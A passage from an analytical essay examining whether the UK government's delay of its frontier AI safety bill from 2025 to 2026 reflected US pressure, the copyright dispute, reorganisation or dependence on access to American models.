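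Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July. Days before he took office, British diplomats sought to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies (PoliticsHome, *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy*, 2026). In August his government signalled that it was willing to reconsider the digital services tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). These events came too late to be evidence about the decision in early 2025, but they show that the habit of reassuring Washington about technology policy continued after Starmer.

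### What Washington asked for

The documented American demands on technology concern two existing policies, the Digital Services Tax and the Online Safety Act. The tax is a 2% levy on what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children. The February 2025 memorandum names the tax and refers to content rules in general terms, the May fact sheet attacks the tax, and reports of the suspension mention both policies.

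Neither these sources nor the text of the Tech Prosperity Deal contains a demand that Britain drop, delay or weaken the AI bill.

The Americans complained loudly and repeatedly about the tax, so if they had cared as much about the AI bill, some trace of that would probably have surfaced. But the tax was costing American companies money, whereas the bill had no published text, so Washington had little to object to. British officials could also have held the bill back without any American request, if they guessed that it would cause trouble.

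American officials could also have made a private request that does not appear in the public record. The largest release of relevant papers is the Cabinet Office's *Return to an Address of the Honourable the House of Commons* (2026), which Parliament forced the government to publish after Mandelson's dismissal. When it gathered the papers, the government left out diplomatic telegrams and briefing materials, which are the most likely to describe any request from American officials. It redacted other passages to protect international relations, and Mandelson declined to hand over information from his personal phone.

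The government's handling of the other two disputes suggests that it was prepared to consider changing technology policy to suit the Trump administration. *US puts £31bn tech 'prosperity deal' with Britain on ice*, a Guardian article reprinted by the Sylhet Mirror, reports that during the trade talks of spring 2025 the government drew up proposals to reduce what American companies paid under the Digital Services Tax by spreading the tax over more firms. It also reports that officials promised to review how the online safety rules were enforced. Yet the tax stayed as it was, and in December ministers were insisting that they would not negotiate away digital regulation, even with the technology deal suspended.

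The government's defence of the tax and the Online Safety Act is a poor guide to whether it would have defended the AI bill. Abolishing the tax would have cost the Treasury revenue, and weakening the Act would have meant a public retreat on child protection. Postponing an unpublished bill required no vote or announcement, so it was the easiest option if ministers wanted to offer Washington something or just avoid provoking it.

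It is also less clear than in 2025 that Washington would object to such a law. In June 2026 Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, told the Lords that the Trump administration had that week issued an executive order "compelling new AI frontier models to be submitted for review" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). If she described the order correctly, the US was by then asking developers for something close to what Kyle proposed in 2024.

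## What became of the bill from June 2025 to December 2026

In June 2025 ministers dropped the short bill in favour of a wider one that would cover copyright as well as safety. Tech Monitor, citing The Guardian, reported that this delayed legislation by at least a year. The new bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which sources thought could come in May 2026.

Tech Monitor also states as fact that the first delay came from a wish to align with the US and avoid deterring AI companies, but this repeats The Guardian's February claim and adds no evidence. The government source gave a different reason for the second delay: "We feel we can use that vehicle to find a solution on copyright." The source added that the work would begin in earnest once a separate data bill had passed.

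### The copyright dispute

AI developers train their models on huge quantities of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Many authors, musicians and publishers argue that this breaks existing law, and they want payment and a say in how their work is used. Developers deny infringing and want looser rules. In late 2024 the government consulted on a compromise that leaned towards developers because it would let them train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. *AI and copyright*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says the consultation drew more than 11,500 responses and that the government had not formally replied by mid-2025.

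Meanwhile the dispute had spread to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which ministers had never meant to use for copyright reform. Peers repeatedly added amendments that would have forced AI developers to disclose which works they had used, but MPs kept removing them. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush supported campaigns against the opt-out plan. To get the data bill through, the government promised to deal with copyright as a whole in later legislation. Baroness Jones, a technology minister, told peers in June that she expected any comprehensive AI law to address the creative sector.

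The government had tied the AI bill to copyright, which explains a long delay even without Trump's influence. The data bill became law in June 2025 and gave the government nine months to publish an economic assessment and a report with proposals. Both were due by March 2026, so an AI bill that depended on them was unlikely to come before that spring. Chris Bryant, the minister handling the issue, had told MPs in March 2025 that primary legislation on copyright might take "another 12 to 18 months, or even two years". He also said the government would not go ahead with its package until copyright owners had a technical way to reserve their rights, which nobody had yet developed.

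The copyright dispute does not explain the first delay nearly as well. The copyright consultation was already open when the government promised, in January 2025, to consult on the AI bill that spring, and the Labour sources who spoke to The Guardian in February gave other reasons for holding the bill back. Ministers also chose to combine the two subjects. They could have passed a few clauses on testing frontier models and left copyright for later, and Kyle had assured technology firms in 2024 that he would keep other people's causes out of the bill. A minister who wanted to regulate frontier AI quickly would probably not have tied it to such a bitterly contested issue.

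So the June decision is good evidence that domestic politics prolonged the delay. But we would expect the same decision if ministers had already lost their enthusiasm for the bill, for whatever reason, and welcomed a respectable reason to postpone it. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cited by Tech Monitor, 88% of people wanted the government to have the power to halt AI products that posed severe risks, so public opinion was not holding ministers back.

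### Ministers' answers that summer

On 25 June 2025 an MP asked Kyle's department when it would bring forward proposals on AI. Bryant replied that "as soon as we have legislative proposals on AI, we will introduce them" (Hansard). The Liberal Democrat spokesperson then cited Trump's plan to ban US states from regulating AI for ten years, argued that Britain could not rely on America for sensible rules, and called for an international AI safety agency based in the UK. Bryant called this "a fair point" and said the idea was under consideration. His reply showed little effort to please Washington, but it made no commitment.

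Vallance gave more detail on 21 July, when Lord Holmes asked about the missing consultation (Parallel Parliament, 2025). His answer confirmed on the record that the plan had changed. In February he had said the bill would cover only frontier AI. Now he said ministers were "looking at an AI Bill that would go across", meaning across AI generally, and would consult on that. He said it would be "very wrong to try to rush" and repeated his case for working with other countries, naming the US and the EU together.

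Viscount Colville gave Vallance a chance to defend the original idea by asking whether Google's conduct added to the pressure to put testing into law. Google had promised at the Bletchley summit to publish details of how it tested its frontier models, Colville said, but had released Gemini 2.5 in March without them. Kyle had told MPs seven months earlier that the time had come to put testing into law. Vallance agreed that safety was important and described the work of AISI, which still relied on companies' cooperation. Copyright cannot explain that answer, because Colville had asked only about testing.

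Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025. Kyle had promised the bill and spoken for it in opposition, in government and before the select committee, so his departure might have slowed it somewhat. But his plan for the bill was already vague, and the bill was at least a year away.

### The King's Speech of May 2026

The speech came on 13 May 2026, in the month that The Guardian's sources had expected, but no AI bill reached Parliament after it. That month, ministers pushed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security and reporting duties for essential services such as energy, water and health. The speech confirmed that this bill would carry over into the new session, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). The day before the speech, the technology department had promised to treat the bill's progress as a priority and warned that AI now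 allowed cyberattacks at a speed and scale impossible a year earlier (MLex's *UK cybersecurity reform imposing tighter rules to feature in new legislative agenda* (2026)).

Ministers were therefore willing to legislate on technology while Trump was president, and were not ignoring the dangers of frontier models. They were placing the duties on British organisations that attackers might target, and leaving the mostly American developers alone. That is equally consistent with a wish to please Washington, the older worry about driving away AI companies, and the fact that the cyber bill was already written.

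According to a press report in September 2026, Starmer's ministers had explored a legal requirement to test models before release, but the work had lapsed. If that is right, officials kept considering compulsory testing, the central idea of Kyle's bill, for some time. The lapse does not favour any one explanation over the others, since such work can end because of foreign pressure, a change of minister or neglect.

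### Burnham's government

Burnham took office in July 2026 and abolished the technology department, which had been responsible for the AI bill from the start. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that peers used an urgent question to press the new government on what this meant for AI and science policy. The Cabinet Office took on much of the work under Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, while Vallance chaired an AI taskforce that reported to the prime minister. A reorganisation like this can easily delay a bill for months, but little of the AI bill remained by then.

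Pressure for a law grew that autumn, after a series of attacks by AI agents on government computer systems abroad. On 16 September, a government spokesperson conceded that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026)). The same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for stronger independent oversight and comprehensive AI legislation, with obligations proportionate to each system's risks. In its reply of 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

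The committee asked for much more than Labour had promised in 2024, so ministers could refuse without abandoning the original pledge. But existing regulators did not cover frontier models, as Vallance himself had told the Lords in February 2025.

Narayan gave the bluntest refusal at Labour's autumn conference, where he said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that Narayan justified this by saying Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner, and a developer with the necessary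 licences can train lawfully.

Even if Narayan had been right about the law, his argument would not have addressed the bill's purpose. Labour had proposed to test powerful models wherever companies built them, and a shortage of British data centres does not make a Californian model safer for its users in Britain. His reasons are so weak that they may not have been the real ones, but they are not evidence of Trump's influence. A minister might have given the same reasons if a crowded legislative programme had left no time for the bill.

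On 12 October Narayan took a rather different tone, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In a written statement to MPs that day, he argued that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to manage the risks (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Kyle had made a similar case in 2024. Narayan's remedy was to strengthen the cyber bill.

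### The clause in the cyber bill

MPs and peers had been complaining for months that the cyber bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it", a phrase from a July debate (Howse, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, 2026). By early September ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). On 19 October the government tabled an amendment in the Lords.

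Accounts of what it would do differ widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest measure to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act) and a consultation with industry would follow. This matches Narayan's statement a week earlier, which mentioned reporting near misses and sharing lessons.

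Smith (2026) gives a far broader reading in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She argues that ministers would gain wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, to test their systems or make the companies run tests, and to penalise those that refused. The power would reach developers indirectly, because the cyber bill covers critical suppliers to essential services. If an energy company or a data centre relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier.

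Smith opposes the clause and describes the most that ministers could do with it, while the government had good reason to make it sound unremarkable. Both accounts can be true if the clause grants a broad power and leaves its use to later rules. Burnham took a position between the two in November, when he said the cyber bill provided ways to add regulatory requirements but did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

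On either reading, the clause is narrower than the AI bill in one important respect. Labour had meant the AI bill to cover the most powerful models because of their power, whereas the cyber bill covers a developer because an essential service depends on its product, and addresses the risks to that service. An unreleased model would presumably fall outside the clause, although the main voluntary commitment had been to test models before release.

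If Smith is right, the clause is evidence that ministers were not simply deferring to Washington, because they would have been taking powers over American companies while still trying to revive the Tech Prosperity Deal. Under the narrower account, the clause is weak evidence either way.

### International principles first

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons committees question the prime minister. A cyberattack had recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and AISI had written to him about AI risks the day before. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that he told the committee AI was at a "tipping point" beyond which it could do significant harm. Asked whether he would introduce an AI bill, he indicated that agreement on international principles should come before further national law,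 and he gave no timetable.

Burnham's plan was a "Manchester Compact", which he hoped the G20 group of large economies would agree at its summit in Britain in November 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, incident reporting and openness by developers, independent evaluation of risks, and the use of AI for beneficial ends. He accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit. He had already discussed the plan with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

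This is Vallance's case for common rules, with a forum and a date added. It is difficult to reconcile with a policy of avoiding whatever Trump dislikes, since the administration had refused to sign a much vaguer text in Paris and Burnham was now asking it to accept independent evaluation of American models. But the G20 works by consensus and the US is a member, so if Britain waited for agreement there, Washington could in practice hold up a British law without objecting to it.

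### Access to the models

Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that he did not want independent testing before release to become a legal duty, as Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*. He said Britain might take such a step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also thought that no country could pass a law of this kind alone, because frontier development was largely a contest between the US and China. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away. Corbett (2026) also covered the interview, in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

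Both the public's access to models on sale and AISI's access before release are at stake. Constantin, citing The Guardian, writes that officials feared the institute could lose this early access if a new regulator were created. Companies may well be more open with a tester that cannot punish them. But this would also mean that the institute could see the models only as long as it posed no threat to the companies, which is the weakness Kyle had wanted to fix.

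Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He was right about the law. Britain sets safety standards for imported cars and medicines, so it could also regulate AI developers based abroad, although Reynolds had suggested there would be "no one to regulate". Byrne's reply does not settle whether the companies would accept the terms or give up sales in Britain.

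Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. In the EU, which has a general AI law, the figure was 11%. Smith presents these figures as a warning, but they can also be read as reassuring, because the UK had its 7% without any AI bill and the great majority of models arrived on time even in the EU. The figures do not show how developers would respond to a compulsory test before release, which could delay a launch in a way most rules do not.

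Depending on American companies' models is different from deferring to an American president. A British government with no frontier developer of its own would have to worry about access to those models whoever was president, and mostly about what the companies might do. A deferential government would worry about the president's reaction even when access was secure, and might give way on matters unrelated to AI models, such as the Digital Services Tax. Reynolds's argument is plainly about dependence, as was the fear about AISI, at least on its face.

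The two can overlap, because the US government may have some say over who sees the models. In his October statement, Narayan said that the government had been working with the laboratories "and the US government" to keep AISI's access to models before release. If American officials could help to secure that access, they could presumably also obstruct it. That would give a British minister a reason other than admiration for Trump to stay on good terms with them.

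If Baroness Alexander was right about the American executive order of June 2026, deference to the Trump administration explains Reynolds's position less well than it would explain a similar position in early 2025. The order also slightly weakens Reynolds's argument, because companies that already had to submit their models in the United States would have less reason to leave the British market over a similar demand.

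Reynolds was speaking 22 months after the first delay, for a different prime minister and about much more capable models. Labour sources had talked in February 2025 about attracting AI companies to Britain, and Vallance had talked about matching other countries' rules. Neither had mentioned losing the models, so it would be a mistake to assume that this concern played a part in the original decision.
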